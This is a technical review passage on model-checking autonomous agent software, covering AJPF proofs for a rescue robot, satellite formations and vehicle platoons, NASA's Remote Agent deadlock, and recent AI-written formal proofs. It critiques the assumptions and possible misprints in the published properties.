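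In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) tried a compromise in which AJPF runs the real program, builds a model of its behaviour and exports that model to SPIN or PRISM. They developed this further in *Two-stage agent program verification* (2018). The model comes from the code itself, so no separate translation of the agent language can introduce errors. SPIN can check properties faster, and PRISM accepts properties about probability that AJPF's property language can't express.

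But AJPF still has to explore the program to build the model, so this method can't handle an agent with too many states for AJPF. The saving is greatest when an engineer wants to check many properties of one agent.

AJPF is still the standard checker for Gwendolen, and Dennis documented it in her 2024 manual. Engineers now also use it to check one component of a larger robot. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), for example, the component that chooses where an inspection robot goes next has a written contract, and AJPF checks whether the agent meets the contract's guarantees.

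### Does the agent still have to be small?

Fisher wanted a small agent partly because proof methods scale badly. Since then, AI has made one kind of proof much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. A small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof, and the model can try again.

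In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a computer-checked proof of the theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their total length. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than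 64 megabytes. This holds within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers the whole run of a program on the much more common x86 processor. Human experts had guided the AI models.

These proofs concern code libraries and ordinary programs, not agents' choices. None of them shows that a robot will decide well.

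They also reduce human labour, whereas AJPF is limited by computing time. AJPF needs very little human labour once the engineer has written the property and the random world, but its computing time grows with the number of cases, 2ⁿ, which a language model can't reduce.

It might make the enumeration unnecessary. A file of 64 megabytes has about 500 million bits, so one of Anthropic's test programs has around 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. No model checker could try them one at a time. The proofs cover them all with a general argument, as a proof in algebra covers all numbers.

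The same approach could work for the rescue robot. To prove that it never gives up early, it is enough to show that its plans let it leave only when it already believes `found` or `area_empty`, and that no plan later removes that belief. The argument is the same for any number of squares. Before a computer could check it, someone would have to define Gwendolen's reasoning cycle in a proof system such as Lean. Dennis's 2017 definition of the language would be a natural starting point. Current AI seems well able to do this, though the library proofs are only indirect evidence that it can.

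The closest recent work on agents, *Agentproof* (2026), uses model checking to examine workflow graphs, which show the order in which an AI agent built on a language model may carry out its steps. Describing the workflow of an eight-step email-sorting agent to SPIN would take about 60 lines of hand-written code, but *Agentproof* extracts an equivalent model with one function call. Its tests found structural defects in agent workflows. It checks the permitted order of steps, not whether the language model chooses sensibly at each one.

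So the effort of proof is becoming a weaker reason to keep the decision layer small. A better reason is that it is hard to specify what the layer should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report from their work at a verification company that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Anthropic's project largely avoided this problem because nobody wants a library to crash and the libraries already came with tests. There is no ready-made standard for when a robot should stop searching, so someone has to write each property, and an agent with ten times as many plans will probably need many more of them.

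The rescue robot's plans, as Dennis and colleagues printed them, add the belief `leave`, but the printed property is about `can_leave`. This is probably a misprint. If the running program had the same mismatch, the robot would never believe `can_leave`, so the property would hold in every run however badly the robot searched. AJPF would report success, and a proof checker would accept an AI-written proof of the same formula.

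## What was proved about satellites flying in formation?

Dennis and colleagues wrote the rescue robot's program to illustrate their method, but they wrote the satellite program to control satellites, without verification in mind, and tried to prove properties of it only once it was working. *Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space Software* (Dennis, 2010) still listed model checking of the satellite's agent as future work.

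A satellite in low Earth orbit flies between about 250 and 2,000 kilometres up and circles the planet in roughly 90 minutes. Weather, mapping and military satellites use these orbits because they need detailed images. A ground station can communicate with such a satellite for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass. Extra stations or relay satellites in higher orbits provide more contact time, but operators must build and run them. With a single station, if a satellite's fuel line bursts just after a pass, operators can't help it for more than an hour.

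### Four engines

Each satellite's software has four parts, which Dennis and colleagues call engines:

- The *physical engine* runs the feedback controller that fires the thrusters, and operates the fuel valves.
- The *continuous engine* does calculations on request, such as finding a route to a place in the formation.
- The *abstraction engine* is the abstraction layer. It turns readings into beliefs and instructions into commands.
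- The *reasoning engine* is the rational agent.

The physical and continuous engines run in MATLAB, a standard engineering package, and the other two are Gwendolen programs. One of the reasoning engine's plans uses all four engines. The plan's goal is to get the satellite to a position `Pos`, such as the middle of a line.

The agent first sends the continuous engine a `query` for a route, waits for the answer and records that it has one. It then passes the route to the physical engine, which flies it. The plan pauses until the abstraction engine reports `close_to(Pos)`, meaning that the satellite is close enough to its position. Finally, the agent adds the belief `in_position(Pos)` to record that it has arrived. In another plan, the agent instructs the physical engine to hold the position and adds the belief `maintaining(Pos)`.

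The satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes. If a thruster breaks, the agent can switch it to a second fuel line. If the thruster is already on its second line, the agent aborts the manoeuvre, tells the leader of the formation and switches the thrusters off.

Dennis and colleagues tested this software in simulation, where an extra agent called a "gremlin" could break hardware at chosen moments. They also ran it on laboratory satellites, first at Southampton and later at Sheffield, and pushed them off course by hand to see whether they would recover. None of these tests took place in space, so the results below concern a laboratory system.

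### Proofs about one satellite

To prepare for model checking, Dennis and colleagues read through the abstraction engine's code and listed every belief it could give the agent. There were four kinds: that the satellite is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, which fuel line a thruster is using, and that a route is available. The agent never examines a route and only passes on its name, so one placeholder, `plan`, could stand for every route.

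During the check, a random source of percepts replaced the other three engines. Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the agent reasons instantly, so percepts change only when it acts. This assumption leaves fewer runs to explore, but it excludes cases where percepts change while the agent is still reasoning.

The simplest case has no faults and no messages from other satellites. The agent starts with the goal of taking the middle position in a line. The proof needs two assumptions about the rest of the system:

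□ (A query(get_close_to(middle, P)) → ◇ B have_plan(middle, plan))

□ (A perf(execute(plan)) → ◇ B in_position(middle))

Whenever the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one, and whenever it executes a route, it eventually believes it is in position. AJPF proved that if both assumptions hold, then

◇ B maintaining(middle)

The agent eventually believes that it is holding the middle position. The check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a MacBook. A separate proof that the sensors are accurate would show that the satellite is actually in that position. But Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee that every route will succeed, and suggest that engineers may have to combine the result with probabilities.

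Thruster faults add many more cases. The table shows the number of combinations of percepts the agent could receive after each action, if every item on its list may be present or absent.

| Thrusters that can break | What AJPF proved, under assumptions | Combinations | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| x | The same | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
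| x, y and z | It eventually believes this, or it believes a thruster is broken | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The property in the last row took the longest to prove but guarantees the least about how the agent handles faults, because an agent that did nothing about a broken thruster would still satisfy it.

The result for thruster x is much more informative, but it needs two further assumptions, that changing the fuel line eventually makes the agent believe the thruster is working again and that a broken thruster never leads to an abort. The check also leaves out any failure of y or z.

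Dennis and colleagues could not extend this stronger result to all three thrusters. AJPF had handled the percepts for all three when it checked the weaker property, so the obstacle was the longer formula. The automaton that AJPF builds from a property has to cover the assumptions as well as the conclusion. If one assumption is that a change of fuel line eventually repairs the thruster, the automaton's states must record whether a repair is still due. Each such assumption can double the number of states, and with the four assumptions needed for the other two thrusters, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

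### A weakness in the assumptions

These assumptions are supposed to describe the other engines, but several of them refer to beliefs that the agent adds itself. In the plan above, the agent adds `in_position(Pos)` as its last step. If a programmer left that step out, the agent would never believe it was in position, and the assumption that routes succeed would be false in every run that executed a route. AJPF checks only that the conclusion holds *if* the assumptions do, so it would report success for a satellite that never finished its task.

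The assumption that faults never lead to an abort has the same problem. Only the agent's own plans can add the belief that it has aborted. If a mistake made the agent abort after every fault, including faults it could repair, every run with a fault would violate the assumption, so the proof would not cover it.

It would be safer to write the assumptions in terms of what the abstraction engine reports. For instance, the assumption "If the agent executes a route, it eventually receives `close_to(middle)`" concerns only the other engines, so AJPF would have to check that the agent draws the right conclusion from the report. The published program does contain `+in_position(Pos)`, the step left out in the missing-step example, so this is a limit on what the proof could detect, not a known fault in the satellite.

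### Mistakes that testing had missed

The software had already passed its tests when model checking exposed cases its plans did not handle. In one, the agent has already aborted when news arrives that another thruster is broken. In another, the agent has repaired a thruster, but the thruster then reports that it is broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans to cover such cases, and the final program contains these two:

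```
+broken(X) : { B aborted(thruster_failure) } <- -fixed(X);

+broken(X) : { B repairable(X,Y), B fixed(X),
               ~B aborted(thruster_failure) }
    <- -fixed(X), +! abort(thruster_failure) [perform];
```

If the agent has already aborted, it only deletes its record that the thruster was fixed. If a repaired thruster breaks again, the agent stops trying to repair it and aborts.

Both mistakes depend on information changing quickly. The gremlin could have produced either sequence only if a tester had thought of it. The model checker tried both because it tries every sequence its random source can generate.

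*Verifying autonomous systems* describes a third mistake, in an example where the satellite has to stay on a path. Fuel escaping from a broken line can push the satellite off course. The agent must then change the fuel line and calculate a new route. If it received a message to move elsewhere in the meantime, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to reach two positions at once. The mistake emerged from a failed attempt to prove that the satellite always returns to its path. In the program Dennis and colleagues published, a satellite accepts a new position only if it doesn't already have one.

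The same article gives a property that holds even when some thruster faults cannot be repaired. Eventually, the agent either comes to believe, and keeps believing, that it is on the path, or it tells ground control about a problem. For a satellite that is out of contact most of the time, this guarantee is probably more useful than one that assumes every repair works.

### A leader and four followers

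Satellites need to agree on their positions to fly in formation. Dennis and colleagues had a separate agent, the leader, assign positions to four followers. The leader controls no hardware and has no abstraction engine. It gets all its information from messages, so the list of possible inputs came from the followers' code. The proofs therefore don't cover corrupted messages or messages from other senders.

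The leader tells each follower its position and waits for the follower to reply that it is holding that position. The main assumption is that followers always respond, meaning that the leader eventually believes each follower it has informed is in place. Under that assumption, the leader eventually believes that the line is complete. A second version of the leader starts with a square and then changes to a line.

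| Agent | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | If all followers respond, it eventually believes they are in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader | It never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader | It never believes it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Follower | If its route succeeds, it eventually reports that it is in place | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
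| Follower | It reports this only if it believes it | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| Leader | If all followers respond, it eventually believes they are in a square | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| Leader | If all respond, a line eventually follows the square | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

A check with more states doesn't always take longer. The leader's first check took more than twice as long as the check of a satellite with one faulty thruster, although it had fewer than half as many states. Dennis and colleagues explain that some states take much longer to generate, especially when the agent has to derive beliefs from other beliefs. The leader does this often, for example to work out whether every position in a formation has a satellite.

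The two results about double assignment cover only particular cases, such as the satellite `ag1` and the left position. The formula for the first of them is also weaker than its description. It reads:

□ (B position(ag1, left) → ¬(B position(ag1, middle) ∧ B position(ag1, right)))

This formula forbids the leader from assigning `ag1` to all three positions at once, but allows it to assign `ag1` to both left and middle. The "and" (∧) should be an "or" (∨), as it is in the companion formula about two satellites in one place. This may be only a misprint, but if AJPF checked the formula as printed, the check did not rule out assigning one satellite to two positions.

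The proofs about followers help to justify the assumption that followers always respond, by showing that a follower eventually reports that it is in place if messages arrive and routes succeed. But Dennis and colleagues left thruster failures out of all the checks on the formation, to keep the checks manageable. If a follower aborts, the leader's plan tells that follower to drop the formation, and the leader gives up its own goal of completing one. None of these proofs covers that plan, although it is one of the leader's harder decisions and an operator would want to know that it was right.

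### A decision system that flew

NASA had already let software make high-level decisions aboard a spacecraft in May 1999, when its Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous year to test new technology. Ground controllers gave Remote Agent goals for a period of time and left the detailed commands to the software (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). A planner drew up a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. Monitors reduced streams of data to abstract properties, much as the satellites' abstraction engine does.

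Remote Agent was more ambitious than the Liverpool satellites because it made new plans in flight. A Gwendolen agent chooses among plans a programmer has written, and the satellite's continuous engine only calculates the route.

The team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in Remote Agent in six months of testing on its simplest test computers. Separately, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried model checking on part of the executive in 1997. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model for the general-purpose checker SPIN and found five errors. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

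SPIN explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds, while AJPF took more than an hour to explore 16,609 on a much newer computer. But AJPF does not need a handwritten model of the code, whereas the NASA group took 12 person-weeks to write one for SPIN and had no proof that it preserved every error in the Lisp code.

One of the five errors concerned a task that checks a counter for new events and, if the counter hasn't changed, sleeps until the next event wakes it. If an event occurs after the check but before the task is asleep, the task misses it. The remedy is to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

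On 17 May 1999, Remote Agent began a two-day test in space. By the next morning it had failed to switch off the probe's ion engine as planned. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, because one had checked a counter, then missed an event that occurred before it went to sleep. This was the same error in different code, which a programmer had written after the 1997 check ended. It had not appeared in thousands of runs on the ground.

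The probe was healthy, and the team found the cause that afternoon. They wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough and the error was unlikely to recur soon. On the Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour test with the error still in place and completed the remaining 30% of its objectives. The title of JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) is therefore accurate, though meeting them all took two tests.

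Meanwhile, Havelund and colleagues had set themselves the challenge of finding the error without being told where it was. They obtained the source code on the Friday. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to another, which modelled them in Java. By Sunday a checker had found the deadlock. It helped that members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

That checker was the first version of Java PathFinder, which the NASA group had created after the 1997 exercise to avoid translating programs by hand. It converted Java into SPIN's language. AJPF is built on a later version, which runs the Java program itself.

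The flight also shows a risk in the simplification used for the satellites. The Remote Agent deadlock could occur only if an event arrived between two steps of the software's reasoning. A model can't reveal that kind of error if it treats reasoning as instantaneous and changes percepts only when the agent acts. A Gwendolen agent collects percepts at a fixed point in its cycle, so the simplification is more reasonable for it than for Remote Agent's many parallel tasks. But this fixed point gives no assurance about the software that passes messages between the four engines.

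### Later autonomy in space

This kind of analysis did not become routine after Remote Agent. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, reviews decision-making software flown on NASA spacecraft and rovers, none of them in formation. Software on the Earth Observing One satellite chose new images based on earlier ones. It became the main way of operating the mission and remained so until 2017. Its developers relied mostly on tests and a safety review of more than 80 ways that wrong operations could harm the satellite. The main formal methods they used were *static analysers*, tools that scan source code for common mistakes. Engineers checked the Perseverance rover's onboard scheduler, about 56,000 lines long, in much the same way. The Curiosity rover was an exception, because its engineers also used SPIN to look for timing errors in critical code.

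Chien gives four reasons why formal methods are rare in this field. Specifications are hard to write and may themselves be wrong. Spacecraft software has to represent geometry, resources and several scales of time. There are often too many cases to search, and the work needs specialists. The Liverpool design avoids much of the difficulty of representation, because the continuous engine handles the geometry and the agent receives only a route's name. A scheduler like Perseverance's has to reason about time and resources directly, so its developers can't separate them from the decision so easily. The other three difficulties appear in the satellite proofs, even though the agent's program fits on a page or two.

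Another option is to check each plan just before the spacecraft uses it. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (2020) describes onboard software that would check whether a sequence of commands is safe to execute. Even a planner too complicated to verify could then be used, as long as the checker was sound. Engineers build the checker by translating a formal model of the satellite into Lustre, a language for control software. The paper leaves to future work a proof that this translation preserves the model's meaning.

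## How were joining and leaving a vehicle platoon verified?

A vehicle platoon is a line of cars or lorries that travel close together on a motorway. A professional driver drives the first vehicle, and the others follow it automatically, using sensors and radio messages. Like the satellite formation, a platoon has a leader that coordinates the rest. The satellite proofs included no deadlines, but on a motorway it matters whether a gap opens in ten seconds or two minutes.

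The first trial of lorry platooning on UK roads, HelmUK, was less automatic than this. Drivers had to keep steering and be ready to take over at any time, and National Highways describes the technology as driver assistance.

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues gave each vehicle its own Gwendolen agent, with an abstraction layer between the agent and the feedback controllers. The controllers maintain the vehicle's speed and position in the lane. The agent decides when to join or leave the platoon and when control passes to or from the driver.

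### Joining and leaving

Suppose a driver wants to join the middle of a platoon, in front of vehicle X:

1. The car's agent asks the leader for a place in front of X.
2. If the platoon has room for another vehicle, the leader tells X to drop back. X reports when the gap is about 17 metres.
3. The leader sends the car its agreement.
4. The driver changes lane by hand.
5. The automatic speed controller takes over and brings the car closer to the vehicle in front.
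6. Once the car is within 20 metres of that vehicle, automatic steering takes over too, and the agent reports to the leader.
7. The leader tells X to close up. When the gap is back to about 5 metres, the leader confirms that the car has joined.

By these figures, a car that enters a 17-metre gap is already within 20 metres of the vehicle in front. The agent's program has a plan for this case that switches on both controllers together. The approach in step 5 matters more for a car that joins at the back, which may start far behind. No vehicle has to open a gap for that car, so the leader can agree at once if there is room and no other vehicle is joining or leaving.

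To leave a platoon, a vehicle's agent requests permission from the leader and widens the gap in front of the vehicle to its maximum. It then returns control of speed and steering to the driver. After the driver changes lanes, the agent notifies the leader that the vehicle has left.

Letting one vehicle join while another leaves could be dangerous. Suppose one vehicle drops back to leave, while the vehicle behind it drops back to let a newcomer in. If the first vehicle leaves before the newcomer arrives, the gap in the platoon is far too long, and if the platoon closes up, it may hit the newcomer. The leader therefore handles only one request at a time.

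### Turning the rules into logic

Kamali and colleagues set three requirements for joining. A vehicle may start to change lane only after the leader agrees. Before automatic control begins, it must be in the correct lane and approach the vehicle in front. Automatic steering may begin only when the vehicle is close enough. When leaving, a vehicle needs the leader's permission except in an emergency, and it must keep automatic control on until the gap reaches its maximum.

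Taken literally, the requirement that a vehicle approach before automatic control begins conflicts with the procedure, because the automatic speed controller brings the vehicle closer. The properties that were checked are clearer, requiring the speed controller to wait for the lane change and the steering controller to wait for the right distance.

In logic, the rule about the leader's agreement is:

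□ (G platoon_m(f3, f1) → (¬D perf(changing_lane(1)) W B join_agr(f3, f1)))

Here `f3` is the joining car and `f1` is the vehicle it will join in front of. `D` stands for "does" and replaces the `A` of earlier formulas. `W` means "unless", so its left side must stay true until its right side becomes true, which may never happen. So whenever the car has the goal of joining, it does not start changing lanes unless it believes the leader has agreed.

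The relevant plan, slightly shortened, shows how the program follows this rule:

```
+! joining(X,Y) [achieve] :
    { B join_agreement(X,Y), ~B changed_lane }
    <- +! speed_contr(0) [perform], +! steering_contr(0) [perform],
       perf(changing_lane(1)), *changed_lane;
```

The agent can use this plan only if it believes it has the agreement. It sets both controllers to manual (state 0), requests the lane change, and waits until it believes the car has changed lane. Since a human does the steering, the proof can show only that the agent never requests a lane change too early. An impatient driver could still steer into the platoon before the agent requests it.

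For brevity, Kamali and colleagues print most of their properties in a simpler form, such as "if the vehicle *never* believes it has the leader's agreement, it never starts to change lane". On its own, this property allows a vehicle to change lane first and receive the agreement a minute later. It still rules out changing lane too early if AJPF also explores runs in which the agreement never comes. The agent's decision can't depend on whether an agreement will arrive later, so if it ever changed lane before receiving one, it would also do so in one of those runs and violate the property.

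This argument may not work for the steering controller. The printed property is that if the vehicle never believes it is close enough to the one in front, it never switches to automatic steering. But Kamali and colleagues assume in their model of the whole platoon that a vehicle always closes the distance in time. If they assumed the same when they ran AJPF, every car that changed lane would eventually get close enough. An agent that switched to automatic steering too early would then pass this check, but it would fail the version with `W`.

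### One checker for choices and one for time

AJPF was too slow to check a whole platoon and has no clock, so Kamali and colleagues used it on one agent at a time and checked the timing with Uppaal, a model checker for *timed automata*. A timed automaton is a diagram of states with clocks attached, so an engineer can specify, for example, that a step takes between 5 and 15 seconds.

AJPF ran the follower's actual code. Two small automata replaced everything else, one supplying messages from other vehicles and the other supplying the car's responses to its agent. The check took about 12 hours.

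*Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the work, gives a verification time of about 20 minutes, although its conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties. It explains that random messages and percepts, like those in the rescue robot's artificial world, would have produced too many combinations, so the automata supplied only inputs that could plausibly occur. Kamali and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover completely unexpected input.

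The Uppaal model had a leader and three followers. Checking these properties took less than three seconds, because the leader handles one request at a time and most events happen in a fixed order. The result covers only a platoon of that size. According to the paper, the same check would work for a platoon of any length, but each length would need its own run.

AJPF showed that a car does not start to change lane unless its agent believes the leader has agreed. Uppaal showed that whenever a car has the leader's agreement to join in front of another vehicle, that vehicle has already reported that the gap is open. Together, these results imply that, as long as messages are reliable, the agent never requests a lane change before the other vehicle reports the gap open.

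### The theorem that joins them

Kamali and colleagues state the combination as a theorem about two vehicles, which they say extends easily to more. Each vehicle has an agent program, A, and an automaton, V, for its controls and surroundings. C is the communication between the vehicles, ∥ means "running together with", and ⊨ means "satisfies".

They simplify each part in a different way. V′ and C′ are V and C without their timing, and A′ is the agent reduced to its inputs and outputs, without beliefs or intentions. The requirements are also in two parts: φₐ covers what an agent believes and does, and φₜ covers time. If

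- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ

then the full system satisfies both:

V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₐ ∧ φₜ

AJPF checks the first two conditions and Uppaal checks the third.

The first half of the proof depends on over-approximation. If a message must arrive within three seconds, then without the timing it only has to arrive eventually. Dropping the timing adds runs, such as one in which the message takes an hour, but removes none, so whatever AJPF proves with V′ and C′ also holds with V and C. Each property in φₐ concerns a single agent, so the results for the two agents can be combined.

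The second half requires A′ to have exactly the same timing as A. Kamali and colleagues justify this by treating the agent's reasoning as instantaneous, which is reasonable for a manoeuvre whose steps take 5 to 25 seconds each. This assumption would be riskier in an emergency, since a car at 90 km/h covers the 5-metre gap in a fifth of a second.

The theorem also covers only requirements that can be split into φₐ and φₜ. "The agent believes it has permission" is about belief, and "the car leaves within 50 seconds" is about time. A rule that the agent must believe within two seconds that it has lost contact with the leader puts a deadline on a belief, so neither checker can handle it alone.

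A more practical weakness is that people built the Uppaal model by hand, so Uppaal would not have checked any agent behavior they left out. In 2016 Kamali and colleagues partly guarded against this by writing formulas that described the hand-built automaton and using AJPF to confirm that the real code satisfied them. This would reveal a mismatch only if one of the formulas covered it.

Kamali and colleagues automated much of the work for the journal version. AJPF explored the agent's code and produced a model with 1,396 states. An algorithm removed everything that wasn't an input or output, then merged equivalent states. After further reductions, 34 states remained. The team still translated these by hand into an automaton with 29 locations, since the two tools represent a step differently. They then added the timing.

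Researchers have suggested using the same division in real-time planning. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) describes a robot that uses model checking to choose its next moves while driving, and cites the platoon work as an example of how engineers might also obtain guarantees at design time.

### How long does joining take?

According to the Uppaal results, any completed join takes 50 to 90 seconds, and any completed departure takes 30 to 50 seconds. These limits do not apply to failed attempts, for example when the driver could not change lane.

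The limits are also inconsistent with the published times for each step. Kamali and colleagues allow 10 ± 5 seconds to open or close a gap, 20 ± 5 to change lane, and 10 ± 5 to approach the vehicle in front. They treat switching to automatic steering or back to manual control as immediate.

| Step | Joining (seconds) | Leaving (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gap | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Change lane | 15–25 | 15–25 |
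| Approach the vehicle in front | 5–15 | none |
| Close the gap and receive confirmation | 5–15 | none |
| **Total** | **30–70** | **20–40** |
| **Limits checked in Uppaal** | **50–90** | **30–50** |

The journal version repeats the limits without explaining the difference. Both limits would fit exactly if opening or closing a gap took 15 to 25 seconds instead of 5 to 15. Perhaps the Uppaal model used the longer times and the text has a misprint, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic. If the model had used the printed times, a car could have joined in 30 seconds and the check should have failed.

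The times are parameters that an engineer would have to change for different vehicles anyway. The mistake, if it is one, matters more as a warning that readers can't tell from a proof alone whether its constants are right.

### Failures that the model left out

Testing in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, exposed a more serious mistake. In the first version of the AJPF check, the simulated car reported success whenever the agent requested a lane change. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, but AJPF couldn't detect this because no run contained a failure. After the TORCS test, Kamali and colleagues added failed lane changes to the model and the missing plans to the agent.

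Here testing found mistakes that model checking had missed, the reverse of what happened with the satellites. The theorem requires V′ to be an over-approximation of the real car, meaning that it allows everything the car can do. V′ didn't meet this requirement because it assumed that lane changes always succeed, when the real car sometimes fails to change lane.

The model does not include failed communication. Kamali and colleagues argue that a platoon should dissolve if its messages become unreliable, so their guarantees need to cover only reliable communication. But the verified agent has no procedure for dissolving the platoon or for keeping it safe through a temporary delay. When the researchers added both procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

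AJPF could handle the routine joining procedure but not the harder decision an agent faces when it loses contact halfway through a join. This is probably the largest gap in the work, since the routine procedure is a fixed sequence that an engineer could check on paper.

*Real Hardware Testing of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2017) reports running the code on three Jaguar rovers, where an agent drove the last rover into a platoon of two. The test shows that the software works outside a simulator, but one small platoon is little evidence of how it would perform in motorway traffic.

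### Claims and reservations

Neither AJPF nor Uppaal had checked whether the road was clear. The model allowed a lane change to succeed or fail but did not represent why. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a *spatial controller* to decide whether a lane change was safe.

The controller works with two kinds of space. A vehicle's *reservation* is the road it needs in order to operate safely: the space it occupies plus its braking distance. A *claim* is a stretch of road that it would like to move into, and works like a turn signal. When the agent requests a lane change, the controller places a claim in the next lane and looks for a potential collision with any other vehicle *c*:

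c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

"Ego" is the vehicle making the check, `cl` is a claim and `re` is a reservation. The angle brackets mean "somewhere on the part of the road that the vehicle can perceive". There is a potential collision if the vehicle's claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation.

If the overlap persists after a set waiting time, the manoeuvre fails. Otherwise the claim becomes a reservation, and the car holds reserved space in both lanes while it moves across. It then gives up its space in the old lane.

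Kamali and colleagues did not rerun AJPF, because the new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent in the same order. They say in one place that the agent's code is unchanged, but mention "only minor changes" in another. If the code did change, rerunning AJPF would have been safer.

Another Uppaal check, with a leader and four other vehicles, showed that the model never gets stuck, that joining and leaving are still possible, and that the earlier time limits still hold. The limits hold because the waiting time came out of the existing allowance for a lane change. The result that joining is possible is weaker than it looks, because the successful join Uppaal found could be a run that the over-approximation adds and the real system cannot produce.

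For the main safety result, they reused a proof that Linker had already written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It shows that no two vehicles' reservations ever overlap:

□ ¬∃c : c ≠ e ∧ ⟨re(e) ∧ re(c)⟩

This holds for every vehicle *e*, assuming that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that no vehicle turns a claim into a reservation while there is a potential collision. The spatial controller satisfies the second assumption by design. But human drivers near the platoon have to satisfy it too, and they can broadcast a claim only with a turn signal.

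The assumption about distance is also hard to reconcile with platooning. The paper defines braking distance as the distance a vehicle needs to come to a standstill. A car braking hard from 90 km/h, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 39 metres. If vehicles follow each other at 5 metres, their reservations always overlap. The definition would have to account for the fact that the vehicle in front also takes time to stop, which requires a formula for safe following distance like the one used in proofs about cruise control. The spatial model deliberately leaves out specific distances, so it can't show whether a 17-metre gap is long enough either.

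### Merging and splitting whole platoons

Kamali and colleagues deal with single vehicles that join or leave a platoon. Hsu, Eskafi and colleagues had already verified how whole platoons could merge and split, in work for a California state research programme called PATH, published as *The Design of Platoon Maneuver Protocols for IVHS* (1991). They imagined automated motorways carrying platoons of up to 20 cars, spaced about one metre apart, with 60 metres between platoons.

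The design used only three manoeuvres, two of which were the merge and the split. In a *merge*, the leader of the platoon behind asks the leader in front for permission. The front leader agrees if it is not busy and the combined platoon would not be too long. The rear platoon then accelerates, and its leader becomes a follower. In a *split*, one platoon becomes two, and the first car of the rear section becomes its leader and slows down to open a safe gap.

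Only a car on its own may *change lane*, so a follower in the middle of a platoon must first split from the cars in front and behind. Before it moves, it has to check the next lane and the lane beyond. If a car is in the lane beyond, the follower asks it not to move into the same space. In the later model, cars use claims for this.

Hsu and colleagues wrote each manoeuvre as a set of communicating state machines and checked them with COSPAN, a model checker from AT&T Bell Laboratories. The merge had 80 reachable states, the two kinds of split had 17 and 19, and the complete design had about 500,000. One check confirmed that a car never commits to two manoeuvres at once.

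A platoon sets a "busy" flag while it is manoeuvring and refuses all other requests. Hsu and colleagues decided against queueing these requests because each one could end up waiting for the one ahead of it. For example, the second platoon in a lane might be waiting to merge with the first, the third with the second, and so on, leaving every platoon busy.

Earlier researchers assumed perfect communication, allowed a platoon only one manoeuvre at a time, and could not represent how long anything took. About 25 years later, Kamali and colleagues modelled time and checked the agent's actual code, but they still assumed perfect communication and allowed only one manoeuvre at a time.

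COSPAN checked the messages between cars but not their motion during a merge, which Kamali and colleagues report that other researchers studied in the 1990s. Dolginova and Lynch proved in 1997 that two merging platoons never collide above a given relative speed if their controllers meet certain conditions. This result allows gentle collisions, so a formula such as □ ¬bad could express it only if "bad" meant a severe collision.

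More recent work relaxes some of the assumptions about who takes part and whether they can be trusted. *Formal verification of the on-the-fly vehicle platooning protocol* uses timed automata to check a protocol in which vehicles negotiate which of them will lead. *Exploiting Partial Order of Keys to Verify Security of a Vehicular Group Protocol* (2021) analyses a protocol called Ensemble against an attacker who can interfere with messages. In Ensemble, a vehicle also leaves the platoon if it receives no control messages for a set time; the Liverpool agent had no such rule.

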